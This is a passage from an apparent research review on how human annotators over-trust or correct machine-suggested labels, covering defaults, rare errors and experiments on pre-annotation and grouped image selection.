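Trust should matter less if annotators don't know whose work they are checking, and a screen of grouped photographs doesn't have to mention a model. Researchers could show the same screens to two groups of annotators, telling one that a model had sorted the photographs and the other that a colleague had. If both groups made the same mistakes, trust in machines would be a poor explanation for over-trust in this task.

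The fourth principle poses the biggest problem for grouped selection. Twelve photographs under one heading look as though somebody has already sorted them, which may make the heading more believable than a label on a single photograph. Beck and colleagues derived no hypothesis from this principle because they could not directly observe whether annotators assumed a pattern. With a grouped screen, researchers could at least vary the explanation, telling some annotators that software had picked the photographs as likely wolves and others that it had picked them at random. If assuming a pattern causes over-trust, the first group should accept more huskies as wolves.

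### When checking is worth the effort

Skipping a check to save effort can be sensible. According to the cost-benefit account of reliance, people check a machine's answer when checking takes little effort compared with what they stand to gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. People followed wrong advice less often when an explanation made the advice easy to check, and the amount of money at stake also affected how much they relied on the AI.

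He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, use the same account to explain why AI-generated explanations help in some studies but not others. An explanation helps little unless it makes the answer easier to verify. For most text labelling, they expected that reading a text and then an explanation would take more effort than reading the text carefully and choosing a label.

A simple version of the account can be written as an inequality. Let *q* be the chance, in the annotator's opinion, that a label is wrong. Let *L* be what the annotator loses by missing an error and *c* the cost of a check. Assuming that a check always reveals an error, it is worthwhile when

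*qL* > *c*.

Suppose an annotator earns $15 an hour and loses 20 cents for each missed error. A 1.7-second check, the average Krishna and colleagues measured, costs about 0.7 cents of working time. Checking then pays only if the annotator thinks more than 3.5% of labels are wrong, so it is worthwhile with a model that is 90% accurate but not with one that is 99% accurate. If grouping reduces the check to half a second, the threshold falls to about 1%.

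Grouping should therefore reduce over-trust most where it makes errors quicker to spot. It should help people notice a sheep on a screen of wolves, but do little when a screen of sidewinders has the heading "horned viper", because each snake still takes as long to identify. If grouping helped equally with both kinds of error, that would count against the cost-benefit account.

In this account, *L* is the loss to the annotator, which may be zero even when an error seriously harms the project. A project can fix this by charging annotators for missed errors. But if labels are rejected by default, an annotator can avoid every charge by selecting nothing, so the payment scheme must also penalise rejecting correct labels.

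### Defaults and leading questions

People often stick with the default, the option that applies if they do nothing. In 2003, Johnson and Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed donors. With no default, 79% chose to donate. A 2019 review of 58 comparisons by Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had a sizeable effect on average, though the effect varied widely.

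Psychologists usually give three reasons for the default effect. Changing a default takes effort, people may read it as a recommendation, and they may treat it as something they already have and would lose by switching. In grouped selection, annotators have to opt in to each label. The same annotators should therefore accept fewer photographs when asked to select the wolves than when asked to select everything that is not a wolf. Most of the difference should come from photographs they are unsure about, because a default has little influence when the answer is obvious. If acceptance rates were the same under both questions, annotators would probably be deciding about each photograph before thinking about the click.

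The analogy with organ donation is loose, because donation is a choice about values that people make once, while an annotator makes thousands of decisions that have right answers. Repetition may weaken the default's effect, particularly if nearly every tile needs a click and the annotator comes to see clicking as normal.

The wording of a question can also bias the answers. Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them, which is called acquiescence. In 1981, Schuman and Presser described an American experiment in which about 60% of people agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When other people heard the statement reversed, about 57% agreed that social conditions are more to blame, so the two majorities can't both reflect settled opinions.

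"Is this a wolf?" invites the same kind of agreement. Acquiescence should bias answers less if the question is "Which of these show a wolf?", because that can't be answered "yes". However, this question implies that at least some of the photographs show a wolf, and such implications influence people's answers. In 1975 Loftus and Zanni showed people a film of a car accident and asked some of them about "the" broken headlight and others about "a" broken headlight. The film showed no broken headlight, but people who heard "the" were more likely to report one.

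On a screen of twelve huskies, annotators should select more photographs as wolves than they would have approved one at a time. The opposite question, "Which of these do not show a wolf?", should lead them to reject correctly labeled photographs on screens that contain no errors. Adding a "none of these" button would weaken the hint that some photographs fit the question. If annotators still made the extra selections, the wording would not be the cause.

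### What an unselected tile means

Survey designers have compared a version of grouped selection with single verification. A "check all that apply" question asks people to tick the items in a list that apply, while a forced-choice question asks for a yes or no on every item. Beck compares annotation tasks to web surveys because both present something to judge and a fixed set of answers. Some evidence suggests that layout affects both in similar ways. In one of Beck's experiments, people labeled possible hate speech differently depending on whether the questions appeared on one screen or two.

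In 1994 Rasinski, Mingay and Bradburn found that people chose fewer items when told to mark all that applied than when they had to answer yes or no to each (forced choice). Smyth, Dillman and colleagues compared the two formats 16 times in 2006, mostly in web surveys. In every comparison, people chose more items under forced choice, and they also took longer. The researchers concluded that forced choice makes people think harder about each item, while people marking a list may stop once they have given a reasonable answer.

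An unselected tile, like a blank box on a tick list, can mean "no", "not sure" or "didn't look". Annotators will therefore probably leave more real wolves unselected on a grouped screen than they would reject in single verification, raising the overcorrection rate. If they stop early, the additional missed wolves should be mostly among the tiles they reach last. An even spread across the screen would suggest that they looked at every tile and became stricter.

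The survey experiments don't show whether wrong labels would also fall. Researchers could check labels on photographs of wolves, but most survey questions have no gold answers, so it is hard to know which of the extra ticks under forced choice were correct. People may have remembered more or just agreed more readily, although Smyth and colleagues found little sign of the latter.

They would also have to separate better checking from greater strictness. Signal detection theory, a standard model of judgements under uncertainty, does this by assuming that each photograph gives the annotator some amount of evidence that its label is wrong, and that the annotator rejects the label when the evidence passes a threshold. In the usual version, the evidence follows one bell curve for correct labels and another of the same width for wrong ones. The distance between the curves represents how well the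 annotator can tell wrong labels from correct ones, and the threshold represents how strict the annotator is.

The annotator in the worked example had an undercorrection rate of 30% and an overcorrection rate of 5%. If a new layout made this person stricter and doubled overcorrection to 10%, the model predicts that undercorrection would fall to about 19%. Among the 1,200 photographs, the annotator would catch about 13 more errors and send 54 more good labels for relabelling. A project team may be happy with that exchange, but they should not count it as better checking, because the annotator would be no better at recognising wolves.

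### Rare errors

People miss things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images designed to imitate airport baggage screening. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. When tools were rarer, searchers decided sooner that an image contained none.

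Wrong labels become rarer as a model improves, so annotators will probably miss a larger share of them. This challenges an assumption that survey offices found convenient, that verifiers catch a fairly stable share of errors. Lyberg put that share at about half, whoever did the verifying, and concluded that the best people should do the coding, an idea managers resisted. Suppose one group of coders makes errors in 20% of cases and another in 10%. If the weaker group codes and the stronger group verifies, errors remain in about 10% of cases. If they swap roles, errors remain in about 5%.

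If people caught the same share of wrong machine labels however rare the errors were, reducing a model's error rate from 10% to 1% would also reduce the errors left after checking by 90%. The rare-target effect makes the gain smaller, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. With the miss rates found by Wolfe and colleagues, the errors left would fall from 1.6% of all labels to 0.3%, a reduction of about 81%.

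The Swedish census figures do not settle whether verifiers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Verifiers caught a larger share of errors on household relationships, where 1.6% of codes were wrong, than on industry, where 14.6% were. If only rarity mattered, the reverse would be true. But the industry codes were also much harder, and difficulty may have had a larger effect than rarity.

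Grouping photographs on one screen might help annotators catch errors if they treat each screen as a single search. With a 99% accurate model, an annotator who checks photographs one at a time sees an error once in a hundred questions. If the photographs are shown 12 to a screen and errors are spread at random, 11% of screens contain at least one error. The images in the baggage experiment also contained several objects each, so the rate per screen may be the better comparison. In that case, grouping would reduce the expected miss rate from about 30% to about 16%. If annotators judge each tile separately, errors remain as rare as before and grouping doesn't help. Researchers could test which is true by varying the number of tiles per screen while keeping the error rate fixed.

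Some of the misses may also be accidental responses. In 2007 Fleck and Mitroff let searchers correct their previous answer and found that most of the additional misses disappeared. A grouped screen also lets the annotator undo a click before moving on. But in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that in harder, baggage-like searches, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Similarly, an annotator who mistakes a husky for a wolf would have no reason to undo the click.

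### Defaults against habit

The baggage task resembles the mirror design more than grouped selection. Searchers had to respond to the rare item, and those who stopped too soon missed it. In grouped selection, annotators select the common, correct photographs and leave the rare incorrect ones unselected. Because unselected photographs are rejected by default, grouped selection protects against stopping too soon, the mistake that rarity made more common in the baggage experiment.

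Asking annotators to click every correct label gives no protection against clicking out of habit. In 1997 Robertson and colleagues introduced a test of attention in which people see a series of digits and press a key for every digit except 3. The 3 makes up 25 of the 225 digits, or 11%, and people often press the key before they can stop themselves. The proportions are nearly the same when a model is 90% accurate, because annotators should click 90 of every 100 tiles and leave 10. Annotators can work at their own pace, unlike people taking the test, so they should make fewer slips, but they also work for hours and have a reason to hurry.

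Defaults therefore favour grouped selection, while rarity and habit count against it, and the balance probably depends on the model's accuracy. When half of the labels are wrong, each click requires a decision, and the default should reduce undercorrection. At 99% accuracy, clicking is almost automatic, and most of the benefit may disappear. An experiment could show people the same kinds of photographs with 50%, 10% and 1% of the labels wrong, and ask some people to select the correct labels and others the wrong ones. If defaults matter most, people who select the correct labels should miss fewer errors at every level. If habit matters most, their advantage should shrink as errors become rarer, and could reverse.

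Testing the 1% condition would be expensive. A set of 1,200 photographs would contain only 12 wrong labels, so a measured undercorrection rate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 26 percentage points. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 320 errors, and therefore about 32,000 judgements, even if they were all independent. Researchers can save money by planting more errors, but frequent errors keep annotators alert. Experiments like the one by Beck and colleagues, in which more than half of the scored values were wrong, are therefore likely to underestimate how much people miss when checking a good model.

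## Experiments in which annotators review one machine label at a time

Beck and colleagues tested several of these predictions in one study. They hired 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and showed each person ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each screen gave a figure for one year and one "scope", meaning the company's own emissions, those from the electricity it buys, or those elsewhere in its supply chain. The researchers told participants that the figure came from an AI and asked whether it was correct.

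The researchers varied three things and assigned people at random to the eight possible combinations:

- Half of the annotators had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. The other half only had to reject it.
- For half of the annotators the first three figures were all correct, and for the other half they were all wrong.
- Half of the annotators learned before starting that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the basic £1.95.

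Only the last seven tables counted towards the scores, because the first three were part of the experimental treatment.

### Making people supply the right answer

Annotators who had to supply corrections rejected fewer figures. They accepted more of the wrong ones, as the effort principle predicts, but also more of the right ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. When the researchers controlled for age, attitudes to AI, time spent and other factors, the fall in rejections remained but the difference in accuracy disappeared. The paper's abstract stresses that required corrections made people accept more errors, and does not mention that accuracy did not fall.

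For accuracy to rise two points while undercorrection (missed errors) also rose, overcorrection (needless rejections) must have fallen by roughly five points or more. A project that relabels rejected items can recover from a needless rejection but not from a missed error, so it would be better off without the requirement, even though the requirement didn't reduce accuracy.

Beck and colleagues recommend having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the ones that the first group flags. They did not test a two-group version, but the annotators who only had to reject wrong figures were doing the first group's job, and they missed fewer errors. Grouped selection splits the work the same way when rejected photographs go to a different person, so this is direct evidence for one part of its design. The experiment provides no evidence about the default, because annotators had to mark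 every figure "correct" or "incorrect", and no figure was accepted or rejected if they did nothing.

### First impressions, bonuses and attitudes to AI

Seeing three wrong figures at the start made no meaningful difference to how annotators judged the next seven. This counts against the prediction that annotators decide early whether to trust a source, at least after three errors. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have had firm beliefs about AI, or may have judged each table afresh. They also cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. First impressions may therefore matter in some tasks but not others.

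The bonus had no clear effect either, but it was a weak test of the cost-benefit account. An annotator with an average chance of winning could expect 7.5 pence, less than 4% of the basic pay, and missing one error would have changed that chance only slightly. A project that charged annotators 20 cents for each missed error might well get a different result.

Annotators' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the annotators had answered a six-question survey about AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The annotators who had not taken the survey performed much like the half that favoured AI.

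This finding does not establish that projects should hire sceptics. Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, so suspicion was warranted unusually often. When a model is right 90% of the time, annotators see nine correct labels for every error, and the same suspicion could lower accuracy by leading them to reject correct labels. The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have differed from the others in some way that the survey missed.

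### Over-trust or difficulty?

Annotators caught 82% of spelling errors, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong year or scope. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. At most seven tables carried a wrong figure, so each percentage is based on very few examples. If the four scored errors were one of each kind (counting wrong year and wrong scope separately), annotators accepted about a third of the wrong figures, a smaller share than the half to two-thirds that survey offices found with human coders.

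One table suggests that the 31% doesn't reflect automation bias, in which people defer to the AI when they are out of their depth. The AI's figure for the company BlackBerry was correct, but recognising this required knowing the difference between two ways of counting emissions from electricity. Anyone who deferred to the AI would have got the answer right, but only 21% of people got it right. On the hardest tables, people seem to have followed their own mistaken reading whether or not it agreed with the AI's suggestion.

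The experiment can't settle the matter, because no group worked without suggestions, which Beck and colleagues list as a limitation. The undercorrection rate counts every missed error, whatever the cause. To isolate the effect of the suggestion, researchers need to know how often unaided people would have given the same wrong answer:

effect of the suggestion = undercorrection rate − share of unaided people who make the same mistake.

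Suppose 60% of people working without AI would pick a particular invalid figure from a table, and 69% accept that figure when an AI suggests it. The suggestion then accounts for only nine of the 69 percentage points, so clearer rules would help more than a better checking task.

Response times don't help detect missed errors. Annotators spent an average of 55 seconds per table, whether they judged it correctly or not.

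### Suggestions where no answer is certain

Schroeder and colleagues did include people who worked without suggestions. Their experiment involved 410 crdworkers, although the abstract in the conference proceedings gives 350. The main material was 200 excerpts from small-group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Annotators ticked whichever of 20 themes applied to each excerpt, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions. Five people labelled every excerpt in each of four conditions:

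- no suggestions
- a list of GPT-4's labels under the heading "Suggested tags"
- the same list under the heading "Suggested tags from AI"
- GPT-4's labels highlighted among the answer options.

The researchers then calculated how many of GPT-4's labels the annotators had also chosen. The pull is just as visible under the majority rule that many projects use as it is when all five people have to agree:

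| People who had to choose the label | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Telling people that the tags came from an AI made no notable difference to how helpful they found the tags. Berzak and colleagues also found that reviewers who did not know where the labels came from tended to favour the machine labels. Leaving the model unmentioned on a grouped screen is therefore unlikely to remove over-trust on its own.

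Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without the suggestions and between 66 and 79 seconds with them, possibly because those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about the quality of the suggestions. Annotators who saw suggestions reported understanding the task better, but they failed simple comprehension checks about as often as annotators who saw none.

The change in labels was large enough to alter a study's conclusions. A majority of annotators found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 excerpts without suggestions, and in 19 when they were shown GPT-4's list. A health department reading the second set of labels would think that evidence mattered far more to these residents' vaccine decisions than if it had read the first set.

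The suggestions may have drawn people towards GPT-4's interpretation or reminded them of themes they had overlooked. With 20 boxes to consider for each excerpt, some oversights are likely. In *WhoSaidIt*, where annotators saw the model's answer only after giving their own, the model's answers included several things that people had missed, such as an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

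The inflated scores are a problem under either explanation. When the researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, its average F1 score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, an increase similar to GPT-4's. On one theme, trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A second model would not have been a good substitute for unaided people, because the two models agreed with each other (0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided majority.

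### A case where suggestions raised accuracy

Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021) got a much more favourable result in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*. They asked 54 experienced crowdworkers to sort 79 messages from a phone company's customers into 21 categories, such as "Network Complaints" or "Swap Device". Experts had already chosen one correct category for each message. One group saw all 21 categories in alphabetical order. Two other groups saw the five categories that a model ranked most likely, with bars showing its confidence, and could click to see the rest. The two groups' models differed only in the number of labelled messages they were trained on, 21 for the weaker model and 221 for the stronger.

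| | No model | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's first choice was right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Right category was among the five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Annotators' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Seconds per message | 9.4 | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| Wrong first choices that annotators accepted | – | 11% | 26% |

The gain in accuracy was statistically significant for the weaker model and just short of significance for the stronger one.

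Two differences help explain why this study looks so unlike the one on conversations. First, each message had a correct category, so Desmond and colleagues could tell whether annotators improved, while Schroeder and colleagues could tell only that their labels changed. Second, the models' lists of five suggestions contained the right category far more often than unaided annotators found it, although both models' first choices were worse than the annotators' own. Annotators still had to choose from the list, with plausible alternatives in view. This design is closer to the lists of confusable classes that Volkov and colleagues showed their annotators than to a single label awaiting approval, so its results may not carry over to a screen that shows only "wolf".

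Annotators accepted more mistakes from the stronger model than from the weaker one, as the last row of the table shows. The weaker model's first choice was wrong for about 44 of the 79 messages, and a typical annotator followed it on five of those. The stronger model's first choice was wrong for only about 32, and a typical annotator followed it on eight or nine. This may be why annotators' overall accuracy did not improve with the stronger model, and it casts some doubt on Desmond and colleagues' conclusion that annotators did not over-rely on the model.

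The researchers suggest that people learned to distrust the weaker model because of its confident blunders. Another possibility is that extra training removed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones. The overall rates of agreement with each model allow a rough test. They imply that annotators rejected a correct first choice (overcorrection) about 12% of the time with the weaker model and 10% with the stronger one. If people had merely trusted the stronger model more, the signal detection model predicts that overcorrection would have fallen to about 4% as undercorrection rose from 11% to 26%. The much smaller drop suggests that the remaining errors were harder to spot. This evidence is weak at best, because the two groups had only 35 people in total and different messages counted as errors for each model.

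The models in this study are primitive by current standards. A modern language model would probably put the right category first much more often, so the stronger model's column, which has the higher undercorrection rate, is the better guide to what a project would face now.

### Trained annotators in linguistics and medicine

Machine labels may sway crowdworkers more easily than people who know the material. Linguists have studied this influence longer than anyone else in machine learning, usually with a handful of trained annotators and tasks whose answers are mostly settled.

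In *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010), two annotators marked the part of speech of every word in 50 English sentences. They later annotated the same sentences again by correcting a program's output. A version of the program that was 96.4% accurate labeled half of the sentences, and a version that was 81.6% accurate labeled the other half.

The less experienced annotator improved with both versions, from 94.1% to 97.1% with the good one and from 94.6% to 95.2% with the poor one. The more experienced annotator stayed at about 98% with the good version but fell from 98.1% to 95.8% with the poor one, a difference of about 12 words. The additional mistakes were so obvious that Fort and Sagot attributed them to lapses in concentration. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder when working from scratch.

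These figures are weak evidence on their own, because there were only two annotators and about 500 words in each half, and the annotators had already seen the sentences by the second round. Still, the pattern makes sense, since someone less accurate than the program can gain a lot from its suggestions, while someone more accurate has mainly something to lose. The program also changed the kind of mistakes people made. The experienced annotator's errors were scattered without it, but with the good version that annotator repeatedly marked past participles as adjectives, a mistake the program also tended to make. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a model trained on the labels is likely to learn these shared errors.

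Speed was less sensitive to the program's quality. The experienced annotator needed about 7.5 minutes to label ten sentences from scratch and 2.5 minutes with the good program. Annotators were significantly slower only with a version that was 66.5% accurate. Above that level, they probably spend most of their time reading the labels, whether or not the labels are right. A project could therefore switch to a much worse model without noticing any change in its annotators' pace.

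The Czech experiment by Mikulová and colleagues is better controlled. Four annotators worked on eight texts of 1,250 words each. For each text, two annotators worked from scratch and two started from a program's output. They swapped methods for the next text, so nobody saw the same material twice. Without other aids, they got 95.0% of the grammatical links right with the program's output and 94.5% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long. The people who set the guidelines produced the gold labels by comparing all four versions and settling the disagreements. If both aided annotators had accepted a mistake by the program, comparison with the unaided pair's versions would usually have exposed it.

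Berzak and colleagues found that judges preferred the human-based labels, so the two studies appear to conflict. Their annotators each had two months of training and had labelled about 800 sentences. But the comparison favoured the human version, because two people had worked on it and only one had reviewed each program's output. The programs also had the harder task of labelling essays by learners of English, and got only about 82% of the grammatical links right, judged against the human version. Mikulová and colleagues' program had scored about 91% on similar text, though somewhat less under the experiment's revised rules, so trusting it too much would have let fewer errors through.

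Berzak and colleagues separated the labels that both programs had proposed from those that only one had. When a reviewer had approved a part of speech that only one program proposed, judges preferred the human label in 85% of cases for one program and 74% for the other. When both programs had proposed it, judges preferred the human label in 52% of cases. Comparing two models' labels is therefore an easy way to find approvals that deserve a second look. Skeppstedt (2013), in *Annotating named entities in clinical text by combining pre-annotation and active learning*, proposed making this comparison part of the task by showing annotators two machine versions without revealing which one the system considered more likely.

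Trained annotators also seem to notice how good the suggestions are. *Pre-annotation Matters*, by Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff, compared three programs on a dialect of Alsatian and found that annotators adapted their correction effort to the quality they perceived. This is sensible, but as in the study of phone company messages, it means that people check the model less closely the better it looks.

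Medical projects turn to machine labels because expert time is expensive. For *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two annotators marked names and other identifying details in 2,100 pathology reports. Machine labels made them faster with little difference in quality, although the researchers warn that a poor tool could lower quality and that adapting the tool also takes time. In *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, Lingren, Deleger and colleagues tested for both speed and bias on 1,400 clinical trial announcements. Beck and colleagues cite this work as an example of judging quality by agreement between annotators, which can overstate quality.

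In these medical tasks, the annotator also has to find things that the program left unmarked. According to Fort and Sagot, an earlier study of names in text found that annotators favoured what was already marked and missed unmarked names. Missing a name is the more dangerous error in patient records because it reveals who the patient is. Part-of-speech tagging doesn't have this problem because every word gets a label, so its reassuring results may not apply to these medical tasks.

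### Whether people check less as they go on

Most experiments on over-trust ask people to make a long series of similar decisions, often between 20 and 50. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues tested whether the series itself makes people complacent. They had 47 people read 50 short biographies and pick each person's occupation from five options, with a model's prediction shown for each. The biographies came in ten blocks of five in random order, with one wrong prediction per block, so the researchers could track the undercorrection rate over time.

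Among people who reviewed all 50 biographies in one sitting, the share of wrong predictions they accepted rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, according to the fitted trend. The time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Some of that speed must come from practice. Careless, random clicking would have made people agree with the model less often, but they agreed with it more.

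A second group did the same work in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. If tiredness caused the trend, breaks should have removed it, but the results were inconsistent. Over-reliance still rose among people who also saw explanations of the predictions, and fell slightly among those who didn't. Average over-reliance was higher with breaks than without in one analysis, but not significantly different in another. Several participants complained about the number of sessions, so the breaks may have been as irritating as the long sitting. Each of the four groups had only about 12 people, so one person changing their answer moved a block's rate by about eight percentage points.

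Shorter shifts will help if people accept more errors because they are tired, but not if they do so because the model has usually been right so far. In that case, they need to encounter its mistakes more often. The experiment could not separate these two explanations.

Short experiments probably understate the problem. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that ten tables may have been too few for fatigue to appear, and that having to supply corrections might affect annotators more later in a long task. The annotators for *WhoSaidIt* worked through more than 10,000 items. The rise in accepted errors over 50 biographies can't continue at the same rate for that long, since the share would pass 100% before the 200th, but nobody in these studies measured where it levels off. A project team could measure this on its own data by planting a known error at a random place in every block of work, as the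 biography experiment did. The team would then plot the share of planted errors that annotators accept against the number of items they have already checked.

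## Experiments on labelling and checking in groups

No experiment found so far tests grouped selection directly. In such a test, some annotators would pick from screens of photographs that a model had labelled "wolf", for example, while others would see the same photographs one at a time. The test would compare the time annotators took and the wrong labels they accepted with each method. The nearest experiments all lack part of this design. Several let people label a whole group with one click, others compare two kinds of grouping, and most measure speed but not the errors that people let through.

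### One click for the group or one for each item

*A survey of image labelling for computer vision applications* (Sager, Janiesch and Zschech, 2021) describes two main types of image labelling tool. In a tagging tool, the annotator sees one picture and enters every label that applies. In a browsing tool, the annotator sees one label above a grid of pictures and selects the pictures that fit. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) lists ImageNet and Places among the collections built by browsing, and COCO among those built by tagging. It recommends browsing for fast work where precision matters less.

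Grouped selection is browsing after a model has sorted the pictures. A 2008 comparison by Yan and colleagues, cited by Sager and colleagues, concluded that browsing works best for common labels and tagging for rare ones. Sorting should therefore help with rare labels, because wolves may be rare in the whole collection but are common among the pictures that a model has labelled "wolf".

Some browsing tools require a separate decision for each picture. *INQUIRE* (2024), a test of how well programs find nature photographs that match a written query, used a grid where every photograph starts as "Not relevant" with a red border. A click changes it to "Relevant" and turns the border green. Because photographs are rejected by default, you can't tell from the finished labels how much of the grid anyone looked at.

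In group-based labelling, a program gathers pictures that look alike, and the annotator gives the whole group one label. In a version that Wigness and colleagues published in 2018, the groups range from broad ones such as "animal" to narrow ones such as "German shepherd". The annotator can label a group or report that it is too mixed, but can't remove individual pictures.

Sager and colleagues point out that this method introduces errors into the labels, because some pictures in a group won't belong there. They also report that Wigness and colleagues' method gave a classification accuracy up to 15% higher than traditional approaches after 15 minutes of work. So for training data, many slightly noisy labels can be more useful than a few clean ones. This doesn't apply to test data, where wrong labels distort the score no matter how many others are right.

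Rejecting mixed groups is only a partial safeguard. With a 90% accurate model, only 28% of 12-picture groups would be free of errors, so a strict annotator would reject most groups and save little time. Annotators will be tempted to accept groups that contain a few huskies.

The two designs differ most when the annotator looks at only part of the screen. Take the 1,200 photographs from the worked example, in 100 screens of 12, with 120 wrong labels scattered at random. Suppose the annotator looks at three photographs per screen and judges those three perfectly:

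| | One click approves the screen | One click per photograph |
|---|---|---|
| What the annotator does | Approves the 73 screens where all three look right | Clicks the 270 wolves among the 300 photographs examined |
| Labels kept | 875 | 270 |
| Wrong labels among them | 66 | 0 |
| Photographs sent for relabelling | 325 | 930 |

An accidental click also does more damage when it covers a group, since approving the wrong screen can spoil twelve labels instead of one. Separate clicks don't prevent errors that come from a misunderstanding, however, such as thinking that huskies are wolves.

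### Approving groups of machine labels

*AI-Assisted Human Labeling* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2021) came closest to comparing groups with single items. The study recruited 156 people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and compared labelling records one at a time with labelling them in AI-assisted batches, where one action labels several records. It also varied the quality of the AI to study over-reliance.

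A batch shows several records together and applies one decision to all of them, so this design changes two things at once. Grouped selection shows records together without the shared decision. If people accept more wrong labels or work faster in batches, the shared decision may be the cause. Separate clicks might then prevent the extra errors, but grouped selection would not bring the same gain in speed. A third condition, with the records side by side but a separate click for each, would show which change matters.

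*Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution* (2022) studied a later stage of group labelling, when people have labelled the same item differently and someone has to settle the conflict. This can be slow and expensive. Many projects automatically take the majority's label because it is often correct. The researchers let 144 people automate groups of these conflicts to find out whether and how they would rely on the automation.

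Here too, one action covers the whole group, and every item in the group is one that people have already found difficult. If majority labels were right slightly less than 80% of the time, as in Harris's medical coding when one of three coders disagreed, automatically resolving 50 conflicts at once by majority label would put at least ten wrong labels into the dataset. The same action would be much safer on items where everybody agreed, but those items have no conflict to resolve.

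*AI Assisted Data Labeling with Interactive Auto Label* describes an IBM tool that groups predicted labels for people to review and apply, and keeps learning from their work. If someone approves a group containing a systematic mistake, the tool may learn the mistake and offer more groups that contain it. If people had to decide on each item separately, there would be at least some chance of a correction in every group.

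### Sorting photographs by predicted class

In *cVIL*, Matt, Zeppelzauer and Waldner (2024) measured accuracy as well as time. Their tool sorts photographs by the class a model predicts and draws a curve of the model's uncertainty for each class. It calculates uncertainty as one minus the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. If a model gives a photograph a 50% chance of showing black hair and a 30% chance of brown, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.8.

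The annotator selects a stretch of the curve and sees the most uncertain photographs in it. Clicking a photograph labels only that one, while pressing a button labels everything in the selection, including photographs that don't fit on the screen. Showing the most uncertain photographs first makes sense, because if their labels are right, the others probably are too. But the method is worst at catching high-confidence mistakes, such as a husky confidently labelled as a wolf, because the annotator approves those labels without seeing the photographs.

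Sixteen people with a background in computer science used this tool and a comparison tool, labelling a set of 2,000 portraits with each. They sorted one set by whether the person had black or grey hair, and the other by whether the person wore glasses. The comparison tool displayed the portraits as dots on a map, with similar ones close together, and let people draw a loop around several dots to label them all.

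Median accuracy was 98.4% with the class-based tool and 96.05% with the map, or about 32 wrong labels instead of 79. This difference was statistically significant. Median time fell from about 18.5 minutes to 16, which was not significant. Thirteen of the sixteen participants preferred the class-based tool. Participants said it was easier to concentrate on one class because they only had to look for photographs that didn't belong.

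That comment supports grouped selection, which also presents one class at a time. The accuracy figures are harder to apply. Both tools allowed group labelling, so the experiment compares two ways of forming groups and can't show whether groups are better than single items. The figures also include the model's predictions for portraits that nobody labelled, so they don't measure how many wrong labels people approved.

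Group labelling doesn't seem to have produced the improvement. People who labelled about 100 portraits individually with the class-based tool were as accurate as people who labelled about 600 individually with the map. The number of portraits they labelled in batches made no significant difference with either tool. The class-based tool may have helped mainly by making it easier to find the portraits that most needed individual attention.

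All these accuracy and time figures exclude one participant, who chose the wrong class before labelling a batch and so drastically reduced accuracy. Matt and colleagues note that the same mistake was possible with the map, and propose a warning when the chosen class doesn't match the curve. Excluding this participant is reasonable for comparing two displays, but a project deciding whether to allow group labelling at all should count the mistake, because with dozens of annotators it would probably happen again.

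When training the model in their simulations, the researchers gave a label from a batch a tenth of the weight of a label that the simulated user had assigned individually. Other projects could copy this precaution, which requires only a record of how each label was assigned. The simulations can't measure over-trust, though, because the simulated user always ended a batch just before the first wrong prediction.

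### How much time sorting saves

Plud, by Mousavi and colleagues, mixes the two designs. The expert removes photographs one by one, but a single label covers the rest. In a test with one user, Plud cut the time by roughly two-thirds or more compared with a single unsorted page.

An unsorted page is a weak baseline, because the user had to go through it again for every class. Mousavi and colleagues also suspect that scrolling through so many images caused confusion. Doubling the number of photographs from 150 to 300 more than tripled the time on the unsorted page and multiplied it by about 2.5 with groups. Even with groups, the user needed 1.9 seconds per photograph for the smaller set and 2.3 for the larger one, compared with 1.7 for a single yes/no question in Krishna and colleagues' study. The tasks and materials were too different for a strict comparison, but the figures don't suggest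 that Plud would be faster than single verification.

The same user also labelled the same photographs with both methods, so the user already knew the photographs when using the second method, which gave that method an advantage. With only one user, the researchers could not balance the order of the methods.

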